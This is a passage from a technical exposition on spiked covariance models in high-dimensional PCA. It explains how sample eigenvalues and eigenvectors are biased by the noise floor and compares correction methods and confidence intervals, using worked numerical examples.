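The off-diagonal entries are much smaller, so T is close to aI. Adding aI to a matrix raises every eigenvalue by a without changing the eigenvectors.

The spike's part has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ℓ|z|²/n. This is close to ℓ, because the n entries of z have an average square near 1. So K has one eigenvalue near ℓ + a and n − 1 eigenvalues near a. In Example B the floor is 1,000, which puts the three spikes near 1,100, 2,000 and 11,000. The exact formula for a flat tail, rearranged, is

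ρ = ℓ + γτ + γτ²/(ℓ − τ).

The last term is there because T is not exactly aI. It adds 10 for the spike of 100, 1 for the spike of 1,000, and almost nothing for the spike of 10,000.

How level the floor is depends on how many tail directions share the variance. If the tail eigenvalues are t₁, t₂ and so on, a useful count is

m = (t₁ + t₂ + …)²/(t₁² + t₂² + …),

which equals the number of tail directions when the tail is flat and is smaller when a few of them dominate. When m is far above n, the eigenvalues of T lie within a fraction of about 2√(n/m) of the floor. That is 6% in Example B. With the uneven tail considered earlier, in which a fifth of the directions have variance 3 and the rest 0.5, m falls to about 50,000 and the spread rises to 9%, but the floor stays at 1,000. An uneven tail can thus produce false spikes while hardly changing how far a large true spike is lifted.

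Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, proved that T/a converges to the identity matrix when n is fixed and m tends to infinity. The data need not be Gaussian, and the coordinates can be weakly dependent. But the dimension may have to be very large before the limit is a good approximation. If the tail eigenvalues fall like 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., m tends to infinity but is only about 89 with 100,000 dimensions. With 100 samples, such a tail has no level floor.

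The samples must also have similar amounts of noise. Jung and Marron include a counterexample by John Kent in which each sample's noise has one of two sizes. Suppose that Example B has no spike and that the noise variance is 1 for half the samples and 4 for the other half. Every population eigenvalue is then 2.5, which gives a floor of 2,500. But the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix K are near 1,000 or 4,000, and so are its eigenvalues. An analyst who expected a level floor would mistake the larger eigenvalues for about 50 spikes. An easy way to catch this is to check the diagonal of K, which contains the squared length of each sample.

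### The angle of the sample eigenvector

The same approximation gives the angle. The top eigenvector w of K points almost along z, and the matching eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix is v = Xᵀw/√(nλ). Since Xu = √ℓ · z, the inner product of v with the true direction u is

uᵀv = √ℓ · zᵀw/√(nλ).

Substituting zᵀw ≈ √n and λ ≈ ℓ + a gives

χ ≈ ℓ/(ℓ + a), or equivalently tan²θ ≈ a/ℓ,

where θ is the angle between u and v. The overlap is approximately the share of the sample eigenvalue that comes from the spike. If half the sample eigenvalue is floor, the angle is 45 degrees.

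The table gives the results for Example B, using the exact flat-tail formulas.

| Spike | Sample eigenvalue | Ratio to the spike | Angle | Population variance along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,110 | 11.1 | 73.5° | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 2.0 | 45° | 500 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 | 17.5° | 9,091 |

The last column is the variance that new samples would have along the sample eigenvector. For a flat tail it is χℓ + (1 − χ)τ, and Seo derives its limit for uneven tails. For the smallest spike, the 100 samples have a variance of 1,110 along v, but new samples would have a variance of only 9. PCA finds the direction in which these 100 samples vary most, and with 100,000 dimensions that direction can fit their noise very closely.

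Shen and co-authors proved in 2013 that, for a flat tail and Gaussian data, the ratio of the sample eigenvalue to the spike tends to 1 + pτ/(nℓ) and the cosine of the angle tends to (1 + pτ/(nℓ))^(−1/2). Fan and Wang, who recount this result, extended it to uneven tails and added the limiting distributions. They make three main assumptions:

- The number of spikes is fixed, neighbouring spikes differ by at least a fixed percentage, and the tail eigenvalues stay between two positive bounds.
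- p exceeds n, and p/(nℓ) stays bounded for every spike.
- The standardised coordinates along the population eigenvectors are independent, with tails about as light as those of a Gaussian.

Under these assumptions, √n(λ/ℓ − 1 − a/ℓ) is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and variance κ − 1, where κ is the kurtosis of the coordinate along the spike (3 for Gaussian data). The centre, 1 + a/ℓ, may be off by an amount of order √(p/n)/ℓ, which is negligible if ℓ is much larger than √p. In Example B, √p is 316, so the approximation is suitable for the two larger spikes but not for the spike of 100.

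The full formula for ρ is better for a weak spike, and it doesn't require a fixed ratio p/n. In Seo's setting, where p/n grows and the spikes are of order √(p/n), the result for a flat tail is the same formula in different units. Cai and colleagues also derive it for spikes far above p/n, with p/n in place of its limit. So an analyst with a single data set doesn't have to decide which limit applies.

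The eigenvector theorem also describes the part of v outside the spike directions. For Gaussian data, Fan and Wang show that this part is random and, once each coordinate is rescaled to allow for its tail variance, equally likely to point in any direction. They conclude that correcting the direction of v is almost impossible. In contrast, the eigenvalue's main error is a known kind of shift, which an analyst can estimate and subtract.

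Although nobody can tell which way v is wrong, the size of its error is predictable. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* quotes a result for a fixed number of samples in which p/ℓ tends to a constant. With Gaussian data and a flat tail, the squared cosine then behaves like

C/(C + pτ/ℓ),

where C is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom, the sum of n squared standard normal numbers. For the spike of 1,000 in Example B, this puts the angle between about 41 and 49 degrees in 95% of data sets. With 5 samples and the same ratio of floor to spike, the range would be 32 to 68 degrees.

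### When both errors disappear

The uncorrected eigenvalue and eigenvector both become accurate only if a/ℓ tends to zero, which for tails of bounded variance means that p/(nℓ) tends to zero. Fan and Wang state this as a necessary and sufficient condition. *A General Framework* also covers the opposite extreme, where p/(nℓ) tends to infinity and the sample eigenvector ends up at right angles to the true direction.

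Only the product nℓ matters here, so more samples can make up for a smaller spike. In Example B, 100 samples are enough to estimate the eigenvector for the spike of 10,000 to within 17.5 degrees. For a spike of 100, the same accuracy takes about 10,000 samples.

The number of variables matters less than the condition suggests if a hidden cause affects them all. Suppose that every variable has variance 1 and every pair has correlation r, an example that Cai and colleagues mention. The spike is 1 + (p − 1)r and each tail eigenvalue is 1 − r. For large p this gives

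a/ℓ ≈ (1 − r)/(nr),

and p has dropped out. Extra variables raise the floor, but they raise the spike in the same proportion. The angle is about 45 degrees when the correlation is 1/n, however many variables there are.

If the cause affects only a fixed set of variables, each new variable adds to the floor but not to the spike. Fan and Wang use this contrast to reconcile two earlier results. Iain Johnstone and Arthur Lu showed that PCA fails for spikes of fixed size unless p/n tends to zero, while Fan and co-authors found PCA reliable when the causes affect most variables, even when p is much larger than n.

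Another way to express the condition is through the effective rank,

tr(Σ)/ℓ,

the total population variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and p if the variance is the same in every direction. With a single spike it equals 1 + na/ℓ, so a/ℓ is essentially the effective rank per sample. Vladimir Koltchinskii and Karim Lounici showed in 2014 that effective rank governs the error of the whole sample covariance matrix. As Fan and Wang describe the result, the matrix is accurate when the effective rank is small compared with n. Fan and Wang's own theorems also cover the case where the two are of the same order. There the errors no longer vanish, but they settle at predictable values.

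In Example B, the effective ranks are about 1,001, 101 and 11, and there are n = 100 samples. The obvious way to estimate effective rank from the data is to divide the sum of the sample eigenvalues by the largest one. This estimate can never be above n, because at most n sample eigenvalues are nonzero and none exceeds the largest. For the three spikes it is about 90, 50 and 10, so the last is nearly right but the first is too low by a factor of 11. When the estimate is close to n, the true effective rank may therefore be far higher.

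### Detection without accuracy

When p is far above n, the detection threshold is of order √(p/n), while accuracy without correction needs a spike well above p/n. The gap between the two widens as the dimension grows, as this table for τ = 1 shows:

| γ = p/n | Detectable above | Angle of 45° at | Eigenvalue within 10% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 1,003 | 10,001 |
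| 100,000 | 317 | 100,003 | 1,000,001 |

The first row applies to Example A, whose spike of 9 is large enough to give a roughly correct direction but not an accurate eigenvalue. In the last row, spikes from a few hundred to nearly a hundred thousand are detectable, but their sample eigenvectors are mostly noise.

Seo's results cover this range. When p grows like n^α for some α above 1 and a spike exceeds the detection threshold by a fixed factor, its sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk and settles at a predictable position, with an error of roughly the spike's size divided by √n. But the overlap is of order √(n/p), which tends to zero. For example, if the dimensions in Example B increase from 100,000 to 10 million and the spike from 100 to 1,000, the spike is still about three times the threshold, but the angle rises from 73.5 to nearly 85 degrees.

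*A General Framework* describes the sample eigenvalues as asymptotically indistinguishable when p/(nℓ) tends to infinity. This is compatible with the spike separating from the bulk, because the paper compares eigenvalues as ratios. A sample eigenvalue of 1,110 is only 11% above a floor of 1,000, and with spikes of order √(p/n), this percentage shrinks to zero as p/n grows. The bulk narrows at the same rate in relative terms, so the spike's sample eigenvalue remains outside it.

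The Gram matrix shows what becomes visible at the detection threshold. Its top eigenvector w assigns one number to each sample, and z lists the true standardised coordinates of the samples along the spike. Combining the formulas for ρ and χ gives their squared correlation:

χρ/ℓ = 1 − γτ²/(ℓ − τ)².

This is zero at the detection threshold and rises quickly above it. For the spike of 100 in Example B it is 0.90, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The analyst can therefore rank the 100 samples along the hidden cause quite accurately, even with a poor estimate of how the cause affects each of the 100,000 variables. This is because every variable provides some information about each sample's position, while only 100 samples provide information about each entry of the direction.

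### Sampling error in the eigenvalue

Even when a spike is far above the floor, its sample eigenvalue varies with the sample variance along the spike, ℓ|z|²/n. The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so for Gaussian data |z|²/n has a standard deviation of √(2/n). This is about 14% with 100 samples, 7% with 400, and 1% with 20,000.

The 14% is a percentage of the spike, not of the sample eigenvalue. In Example B, the spike of 1,000 appears at 2,001 with a standard deviation of about 141. The spike of 100 appears at 1,110, about eleven times its true value, even though the standard deviation between data sets is only about 13, or 1.2% of the observed value.

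For other distributions, the standard deviation in Fan and Wang's theorem is √((κ − 1)/n). If the coordinate along the spike has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, κ is 6 and the error with 100 samples is 22%. If the coordinate takes only the values 1 and −1, as when a hidden cause splits the samples into two equally likely groups, κ is 1 and the leading error vanishes because the coordinate's square is always 1.

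Fan and Wang assume that the coordinates along the population eigenvectors are independent. Cai and colleagues allow any linear mixture of independent variables, and find that the error depends on how the spike's direction combines them. Using data built from uniformly distributed variables, they compared two covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues, the two largest being 800 and 200. The top eigenvector involved a single variable in one matrix and two variables equally in the other. With 600 samples and 600 dimensions, the variances of √n · λ/800 were 0.83 and 1.28, compared with theoretical values of 0.8 and 1.4. When a direction averages many independent variables, its coordinate is nearly Gaussian and the variance of the scaled eigenvalue approaches 2. When a single hidden cause affects many variables, this averaging does not occur, and the kurtosis of that cause still matters.

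Adding variables does not reduce the sampling error in the top eigenvalue. Jung and Marron keep n fixed and let a single spike grow faster than p. The angle between the sample and true eigenvectors tends to zero, but for Gaussian data the ratio of the sample eigenvalue to the spike tends to a random limit, a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom divided by n. Fan and Wang summarise this work as showing that both eigenvalues and eigenvectors are consistent, which is too strong for the eigenvalues. With 10 samples, this limit falls between 0.32 and 2.05 in 95% of data sets. Knowing the spike's direction exactly would not help, because the variance along it would still have to be estimated from only 10 values.

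### Spikes of similar size

With more than one spike, the sample eigenvectors can also mix the true spike directions with one another. Consider two spikes, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. Their coordinates are uncorrelated in the population, but in n samples they have an accidental correlation of about 1/√n. The sample covariance matrix of these two coordinates therefore has diagonal entries near ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and off-diagonal entries of about √(ℓ₁ℓ₂)/√n. If the off-diagonal entries are small compared with the gap ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, they rotate the two eigenvectors by an angle, in radians, of about

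(1/√n) · √(ℓ₁ℓ₂)/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

In Fan and Wang's theorem, the same factor is the standard deviation of the limiting Gaussian distribution. The factor does not include the tail floor, because the floor raises both eigenvalues equally.

For spikes of 1,000 and 500 the factor is 1.4, so with 100 samples the typical rotation is 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees. For spikes of 1,000 and 900 the factor is 9.5 and the predicted rotation is 0.95 radians, which is too large for the approximation to hold but shows that the two directions mix almost freely. Sampling error in the variances also causes the samples to vary more along the direction of the smaller spike in about 30% of data sets. Reducing the rotation to 0.1 radians would take about 9,000 samples.

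The plane containing both sample eigenvectors can still be accurate, because rotating two vectors within a plane doesn't change the plane. Suppose the spikes in Example B are 100,000 and 90,000. The factor is again 9.5, so neither sample eigenvector reliably estimates its own population eigenvector. But both spikes are about a hundred times the floor, and each sample eigenvector lies only about 6 degrees from the population plane. For exactly equal spikes, Cai and colleagues prove that the angle between each population eigenvector and the subspace spanned by the corresponding sample eigenvectors tends to zero when p/(nℓ) does.

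How far apart two spikes must be for their directions to be estimated separately depends on the asymptotic regime. With n fixed, Jung and Marron recover each direction separately only if the spikes grow at different rates, such as p² and p³. If the spikes grow at the same rate, only their joint subspace can be estimated consistently. *A General Framework* shows that when n also grows, a fixed percentage difference between the spikes is enough. *On the Eigenstructure of Covariance Matrices with Divergent Spikes* (Diaconu, 2021) allows the number of spikes to grow too, with p comparable to n. For large, well-separated spikes, the limiting distribution of each sample eigenvalue is largely unaffected by the other spikes as long as there are far fewer than √n spikes.

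El Hanchi, Erdogdu and Maddison (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of PCA*, make the point about subspaces precise for a fixed dimension and many samples. When an analyst keeps the k leading eigenvectors, the error of the subspace depends on the gaps between the kept and the discarded eigenvalues, and not on gaps among the kept ones. For Gaussian data, a kept eigenvalue ℓ and a discarded one t add

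ℓt/(n(ℓ − t)²)

to the expected squared error, which is the square of the rotation above with t as the second eigenvalue. Their theorem does not cover p > n, but the formula gives the right answer there if the spike is far enough above the detection threshold. For the spike of 1,000 in Example B, each tail direction adds about 0.00001, and 99,999 of them add up to 1. That matches tan²θ = a/ℓ = 1, the 45 degrees found from the Gram matrix.

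By the same formula, if the analyst keeps the spike of 1,000 and discards one of 900, that one direction alone adds 0.9, almost as much as the whole tail. When two spikes are this close, it is usually better to keep both or neither.

Sample eigenvalues don't reliably show whether two spikes are close. Cai and colleagues show that the sample eigenvalues of equal spikes behave like the eigenvalues of a small random matrix, which repel one another. With Gaussian data and 100 samples, the sample eigenvalues of two equal spikes differ on average by about 25% of the spike's size. In Example B, two spikes of exactly 1,000 would typically produce sample eigenvalues near 2,125 and 1,875. These would look like two distinct components, even though the population has no preferred direction in the plane of their eigenvectors.

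## Correcting the top eigenvalues and stating their uncertainty

Most of the excess in a top sample eigenvalue depends only on the tail, and the other sample eigenvalues show what the tail looks like. An analyst can therefore estimate the excess and remove it. The three common ways to do this differ mainly in how much they assume about the tail.

### Inverting the flat-tail formula

If the tail is flat, one can solve the formula ρ = ℓ(1 + γτ/(ℓ − τ)) for ℓ. With τ = 1 it becomes the quadratic equation

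ℓ² − (ρ + 1 − γ)ℓ + ρ = 0,

and the spike is the larger root:

ℓ = [ρ + 1 − γ + √((ρ + 1 − γ)² − 4ρ)]/2.

For any other τ, divide the sample eigenvalue by τ, apply the formula and multiply the result by τ.

In Example A the sample eigenvalue of 13.5 gives ℓ² − 10.5ℓ + 13.5 = 0, whose roots are 9 and 1.5. The estimate is 9, because the smaller root is always below the detection threshold, and a spike of 1.5 would not produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk. If the sample eigenvalue lies inside the bulk, the equation has no real solution, so the formula doesn't give a spike estimate for an ordinary noise eigenvalue.

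The analyst usually has to estimate τ first. Donoho and colleagues suggest dividing the median sample eigenvalue by the median of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution for τ = 1, because a few spikes hardly change the median. This fails when p is much larger than n, because most sample eigenvalues are then zero and so is their median. In Example A, 300 of the 400 are zero. The analyst can instead divide the median of the nonzero eigenvalues by the median of the nonzero part of the distribution.

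### Subtracting the floor

A simpler correction subtracts an estimate of the tail floor. Fan and Wang build this into a covariance estimator called S-POET (shrinkage principal orthogonal complement thresholding). With m spikes, they estimate the average tail variance as

ĉ = (sum of all sample eigenvalues − sum of the m largest)/(p − m − pm/n),

and then subtract ĉp/n from each of the m largest. The term pm/n is there because each of the m removed eigenvalues takes one floor's worth of tail variance with it. S-POET keeps the sample eigenvectors, and it estimates the rest of the covariance matrix separately by setting small entries to zero.

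In Example A, the sample eigenvalues add up to about 408, or 394.5 without the largest. Dividing 394.5 by 395 gives ĉ = 0.999, so the floor is 3.995 and the corrected eigenvalue is 9.5.

Yata and Aoshima's 2012 noise reduction method is nearly the same. It subtracts from each top eigenvalue the average of all the smaller nonzero eigenvalues. In Example A that average is 394.5/99 = 3.985, so the corrected eigenvalue is again about 9.5.

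### Using the whole spectrum

Neither correction is exact when the tail is uneven. For that case Bai and Ding proposed an estimator in 2012 that uses the harmonic-mean equation directly. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the other nonzero sample eigenvalues, the estimate is

ℓ̂ = n/[1/(λ − μ₁) + 1/(λ − μ₂) + …].

This requires no model of the tail, because the observed eigenvalues already reflect its shape.

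The formula also explains why floor subtraction gives 9.5 instead of 9 in Example A. Subtracting the average of the other eigenvalues from λ gives the ordinary mean of the distances λ − μᵢ, whereas the spike is their harmonic mean. A harmonic mean is never larger than an ordinary one, so floor subtraction overestimates the spike. In Example A, the distances run from 4.5 to 12.5, with a harmonic mean of 9 and an ordinary mean of 9.5. In Example B, where the spike is 1,000, the distances vary less relative to their size, from 937 to 1,063, and the means are 1,000 and 1,001.

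For a flat tail, the difference between the two means, as a fraction of the spike, is

γτ²/(ℓ(ℓ − τ)).

As γ grows, this percentage difference shrinks to zero if the spike grows faster than √γ, as it does when it grows in proportion to the floor. But if the spike stays at a fixed multiple of the detection threshold, the percentage stays constant. It is 10% for the spike of 100 in Example B.

The next table compares the three corrections. In the uneven tail, as before, a fifth of the directions have variance 3 and the rest have variance 0.5. The entries are limiting values, and the first two corrections use the correct average tail variance of 1.

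| Example, tail and spike | Sample eigenvalue | Floor subtraction | Flat-tail inversion | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flat, 9 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |
| A, uneven, 9 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9 |
| B, flat, 100 | 1,110 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| B, uneven, 100 | 1,121 | 121 | 112 | 100 |
| B, flat, 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B, uneven, 1,000 | 2,002 | 1,002 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

The harmonic mean is the best default, since the n eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are quick to compute. The choice hardly matters for a spike as large as the floor.

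Dey and Lee (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Principal Component Analysis and Shrinkage-Bias Adjustment*, prove that an equivalent form of the harmonic mean converges to the true spike for any fixed γ and any bounded tail, provided that the spike is above the detection threshold. They also study a slower method that estimates the distribution of the population tail eigenvalues and then inverts the formula for ρ. The tail estimate also gives the detection threshold, so the analyst can check that the spike exceeds it. The harmonic mean provides no such check and returns a number even for a noise eigenvalue.

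Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Convergence Rates of Spiked Eigenvalue Estimates*, prove that the error of Bai and Ding's estimator is of order n^(−1/2), up to factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of n. An analyst who could observe the hidden cause directly would get the same rate. Their theorem assumes that the standardised data have finite moments of every order.

The paper's general setting allows p/n to tend to zero or infinity, but its theorem on spikes requires the derivative of its rescaled formula for ρ to stay above some fixed positive number. This derivative is at most 1/√γ, so the condition fails when γ tends to infinity. The theorem therefore supports the estimator at a ratio like Example A's, but not when p/n grows without bound.

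Equal spikes need one more step, because their sample eigenvalues repel one another. Jing and colleagues leave all of these eigenvalues out of the sum, correct each one, and average the results. In Example B, two spikes of 1,000 might have sample eigenvalues of 2,125 and 1,875. The corrected values are about 1,125 and 875, and their average is 1,000.

### The right value depends on its use

Recovering the population spike is not always the goal. In Example A, three different variances belong to the top component:

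- The 100 samples have variance 13.5 along the sample eigenvector v.
- The population has variance 9 along the true direction u.
- New samples have variance χℓ + (1 − χ)τ = 0.625 × 9 + 0.375 × 1 = 6 along v.

Dey and Lee prove that the standard deviation of new samples along v, divided by that of the original samples, tends to ℓ/ρ. The variance of new samples along v therefore tends to ℓ²/ρ, which is 81/13.5 = 6 in Example A. Multiplying ρ = 13.5 by ℓ/ρ gives ℓ = 9, and multiplying by ℓ/ρ again gives 6. These results also hold for uneven tails.

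The ratio matters in genetics, where researchers often compute components from one group of people and then place new people on the same axes. The new people's coordinates are too close to zero. Dey and Lee multiply them by λ/ℓ̂, which is 1.5 in Example A, so that both groups' coordinates have the same spread.

Donoho and colleagues ask which eigenvalue to attach to v when estimating the whole covariance matrix. They set every noise eigenvalue to τ, keep the sample eigenvectors, and look for the top eigenvalue that minimises the error. They work through 26 ways of measuring the error, and the best value varies widely between them. Here are four of them, with the results for Example A:

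| Measure of error | Best eigenvalue | Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Operator norm: the largest error in the variance along any direction | ℓ | 9 |
| Frobenius norm: the square root of the summed squared errors in all entries | χℓ + (1 − χ)τ | 6 |
| Nuclear norm: the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the error matrix | τ + (2χ − 1)(ℓ − τ), but at least τ | 3 |
| Stein's loss: the mismatch between the true and estimated Gaussian distributions | 1/(χ/ℓ + (1 − χ)/τ) | 2.25 |

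The population spike itself is the right value only under the operator norm. Under the Frobenius norm, the right value is the variance of new samples along v. Stein's loss compares variances as ratios, so it heavily penalises an estimate that assigns a large variance to a direction where the true variance is small. Since v lies partly in such directions, its eigenvalue must be reduced substantially. For Gaussian data, 2.25 is also the variance that remains along v once the coordinates in all directions orthogonal to v are known.

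The Frobenius norm shows how much there is to gain. In Example A, the squared error depends on the top eigenvalue as follows:

| Eigenvalue attached to v | Squared Frobenius error |
|---|---|
| 13.5, the sample eigenvalue | 95 |
| 9, the population spike | 48 |
| 6, the variance of new samples | 39 |
| 1, ignoring the spike | 64 |

Leaving the sample eigenvalue uncorrected is worse than pretending that the spike doesn't exist.

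The paper's theorems do not cover Example A, which has γ = 4, because both the preprint and the 2018 published version assume γ ≤ 1. The values in the two tables should still be right, because the optimisation is in the plane containing u and v and depends on γ only through the limits for ρ and χ, which also hold for γ > 1. This argument assumes that the analyst knows τ and the number of spikes. If the number of spikes is unknown, the proof must also control noise eigenvalues above the edge, which Donoho and colleagues do only for γ ≤ 1.

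For data more like Example B, *Optimal Eigenvalue Shrinkage in the Semicircle Limit* (2022) treats the case where p/n tends to infinity. It gives closed-form rules for 15 measures of error, and these rules shrink the sample eigenvalues extensively.

### Why the eigenvector stays wrong

In Example A, the best choice of eigenvalue reduces the squared error from 95 to 39. The remaining error comes from the direction of v. Donoho and colleagues compare their rule with an oracle that knows the true covariance matrix but must keep the sample eigenvectors. For the Frobenius norm and Stein's loss, the oracle does no better in the limit.

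Moving v closer to u would require knowing which way to move it. Write v as

v = √χ · u + √(1 − χ) · r,

where r is a direction in the tail. The sample eigenvalues give a good estimate of χ, and Dey and Lee provide a formula for it:

χ̂ = 1/(1 + (ℓ̂/n)[μ₁/(λ − μ₁)² + μ₂/(λ − μ₂)² + …]).

So the analyst can tell how much of v is r, but can't separate r from u. If the analyst knows nothing about u in advance, every direction at the same angle from v is an equally good candidate. Knowing something about u, such as that it is sparse, can make some candidates more plausible than others.

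Correcting an eigenvalue but not its eigenvector can still lead to large errors. For the spike of 10,000 in Example B, χ is 0.91 and the angle is only 17.5 degrees. With the eigenvalue corrected to 10,000, the estimated covariance matrix still assigns a variance of about 0.09 × 10,000 = 900 to the direction r, where the true variance is 1. A larger spike would not help. Although 1 − χ shrinks as the spike grows, the product of the two approaches the floor of 1,000.

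Fan and Wang's error bounds for S-POET have the same structure. They measure the error relative to the true variance in each direction. Correcting the eigenvalues reduces the error within the spike directions to order n^(−1/2). Without the correction, this error also has a term of order p/(nℓ). But the error from the eigenvectors can be of order p/n with or without the correction, and it dominates when p is large.

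This error matters little for some purposes, because r is one random direction among thousands. Fan and Wang consider the risk of an investment portfolio, measured by its variance. The relative error in the estimated risk tends to zero if the portfolio's total weight on the tail directions is bounded and the spikes are far above p/n, although the worst-case relative error over all portfolios does not tend to zero.

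Their simulations agree with this analysis. They generated data with three spikes, between 50 and 150 samples, and p = n^1.5 dimensions (about 1,800 at the largest size). The floor was 20%, 50% and 100% of the three spikes, respectively. Across 200 data sets at each size, S-POET had a smaller average error than both the uncorrected version and the sample covariance matrix on all four measures. As the theory predicts, however, its error did not converge on the relative measure of error in the worst direction.

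Another simulation, with 100 samples and 1,000 dimensions, used the estimated components to predict how many discoveries in a large set of correlated tests were false. The spikes were of order p/√n, well above the floor, and the corrected and uncorrected methods did equally well.

### Confidence intervals

For spikes well above the floor, Fan and Wang's Gaussian limit still holds after the correction, with the same relative standard error of √((κ − 1)/n). Estimating the floor adds an error of only about 1/n, which is small enough to ignore.

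Closer to the threshold, the correction itself magnifies the sampling error. Let

D = dρ/dℓ = 1 − γτ²/(ℓ − τ)²

be the amount by which the sample eigenvalue rises when the spike rises by one unit. For Gaussian data the standard deviation of the sample eigenvalue is approximately ℓ√(2D/n). Inverting the formula divides this error by D, so the standard error of the corrected value is

ℓ√(2/(nD)).

D is also the squared correlation between the samples' estimated and true coordinates along the spike. The standard error is therefore ℓ√(2/n) divided by the correlation, √D. The numerator is what the standard error would be if one could observe the true coordinates directly.

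The table gives 95% intervals (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) for data sets in which the sample eigenvalue equals its limit. The last column shows the result of skipping the correction and using the classical standard error, λ√(2/n).

| Example and true spike | Standard error | Corrected interval | Uncorrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 9 | 1.3 | 6.4 to 11.6 | 9.8 to 17.2 |
| B, 100 | 15 | 71 to 129 | 802 to 1,418 |
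| B, 1,000 | 141 | 723 to 1,277 | 1,446 to 2,556 |
| B, 10,000 | 1,414 | 7,230 to 12,770 | 7,950 to 14,050 |

Only for the largest spike does the uncorrected interval contain the true value.

With very few samples the Gaussian approximation is poor, and a chi-squared interval is better. In *PCA and Eigen-inference for a Spiked Covariance Model*, Bolivar-Cime and Perez-Abreu use the limit described earlier, in which n is fixed and the spikes grow faster than p. For a single Gaussian spike, nλ/ℓ then has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so dividing nλ by the upper and lower 2.5% points gives the ends of a 95% interval for ℓ. The floor is negligible in this limit, but when it isn't, the Gram matrix argument suggests replacing λ with the corrected eigenvalue.

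For a corrected value of 10,000 and 100 samples, the interval is 7,720 to 13,470. Unlike the Gaussian interval, it extends further above the estimate than below it. With 10 samples, it would run from about 0.49 to 3.1 times the estimate.

Bolivar-Cime and Perez-Abreu's main contribution concerns several spikes of similar size. In this case, the sample eigenvalues have the same joint distribution as the eigenvalues of a small random matrix with one row per spike. They use this distribution to construct confidence intervals and tests. Separate chi-squared intervals would ignore the repulsion between the eigenvalues.

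Fan and Wang tested their approximation on 1,000 Gaussian data sets with 50 samples, 500 dimensions and spikes of 50, 20 and 10. The standardised eigenvalues closely followed the predicted Gaussian curve. But with 50 samples the sampling error is 20% of each spike, so this is a weak test for small biases. Floor subtraction should overestimate the three spikes by about 0.4%, 3% and 11% according to the flat-tail formula, and the bias for the smallest spike is only half a standard error.

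### A Bayesian correction

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Analysis of Spiked Covariance Models*, obtain intervals for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors together. They start from an inverse-Wishart prior, a standard distribution over covariance matrices. With Gaussian data, the posterior (the distribution after seeing the data) is also inverse-Wishart, so one can draw independent covariance matrices from it directly and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of each. This avoids the long simulation runs that many Bayesian methods need.

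The uncorrected posterior makes the bias worse because each posterior draw has its own noise in all p dimensions, which adds roughly another floor to the one already in the data. In Example B, the spike is 10,000 and the sample eigenvalue is 11,000. Under the prior settings in the paper's illustration (2p + 2 degrees of freedom and a scale matrix of zero), the paper's formula centres the posterior near 11,990. The illustration uses spikes of 150, 100 and 50, with all other eigenvalues equal to 1. Averaged over ten data sets, both the sample eigenvalues and the posterior means rise above the true values as p grows, and the posterior means rise further.

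Lee and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to choose the prior's degrees of freedom so that the posterior for a particular eigenvalue has the right centre, but each eigenvalue then needs a prior of its own. The other is to multiply each posterior draw by a correction factor. The factor first removes the inflation due to the prior and then multiplies by

1 − ĉp/(nλ),

which turns the sample eigenvalue λ into λ − ĉp/n. This is exactly the floor subtraction in S-POET, so the two methods agree on the centre and the posterior supplies the spread. They leave the eigenvectors uncorrected.

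Their theory requires the floor to become negligible compared with every spike. Under that condition the uncorrected sample eigenvalue would also be accurate in the limit, so the theory doesn't show how well the correction works when the floor is large, which is when it is most needed. For a spike like the 100 in Example B, a tenth of the floor, subtracting the floor leaves a 10% bias, and the posterior has the same bias.

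### When the corrections fail

All these methods require deciding which eigenvalues are spikes. Missing a spike ℓ has little effect on the other estimates, because it raises the estimated floor by only about ℓ/(n − 1). In Example B, missing a spike of 1,000 raises the floor from 1,000 to about 1,010. Counting a noise eigenvalue as a spike is worse, because the correction then gives a plausible estimate of a spike that doesn't exist. For a noise eigenvalue at the upper edge in Example B, floor subtraction gives a spike of 64 and inverting the flat-tail formula gives 33. Requiring the inversion to have a real solution only partly prevents this error, because the largest noise eigenvalue is slightly above the limiting edge in about one data set in six.

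Reporting only detected spikes biases the estimates upward near the threshold. In Example A, the 5% cutoff for detecting a spike is a sample eigenvalue of 9.16, which inverts to a spike estimate of 3.65. Any spike that the analyst reports will therefore have an estimated size of at least 3.65. If the true spike is 3.2, every reported estimate is too high, and averaging over many studies that each detected a spike will not remove this bias. The standard error is also unreliable near the threshold, because D tends to zero there and the Gaussian approximation breaks down.

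Dey and Lee state that no consistent estimator exists for a spike below the threshold. If no eigenvalue passes the cutoff, we can still put an upper bound on the spike. In Example A, a spike of 5.8 would pass in about 97.5% of data sets, so a larger one is unlikely when none passes.

Heavy-tailed data mainly affect the intervals. If the coordinate along the spike has a Laplace distribution (κ = 6), a nominal 95% interval based on the Gaussian value κ = 3 contains the true spike only about 78% of the time. One can estimate κ from the entries of the Gram eigenvector w, which track the samples' true coordinates when the spike is well above the threshold, but 100 samples give only a rough estimate. If the fourth moment is infinite, neither κ nor the Gaussian limit exists.

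Extreme values in the noise can also create a false spike. If one of the 100 samples in Example B has ten times the usual noise variance, its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix is about 10,000. This produces a sample eigenvalue of about 10,000 and, after floor subtraction, an apparent spike of 9,000. An eigenvector w with nearly all its weight on one sample is a sign of this kind of false spike, because a hidden cause that affects the whole population would spread the weight over many samples.

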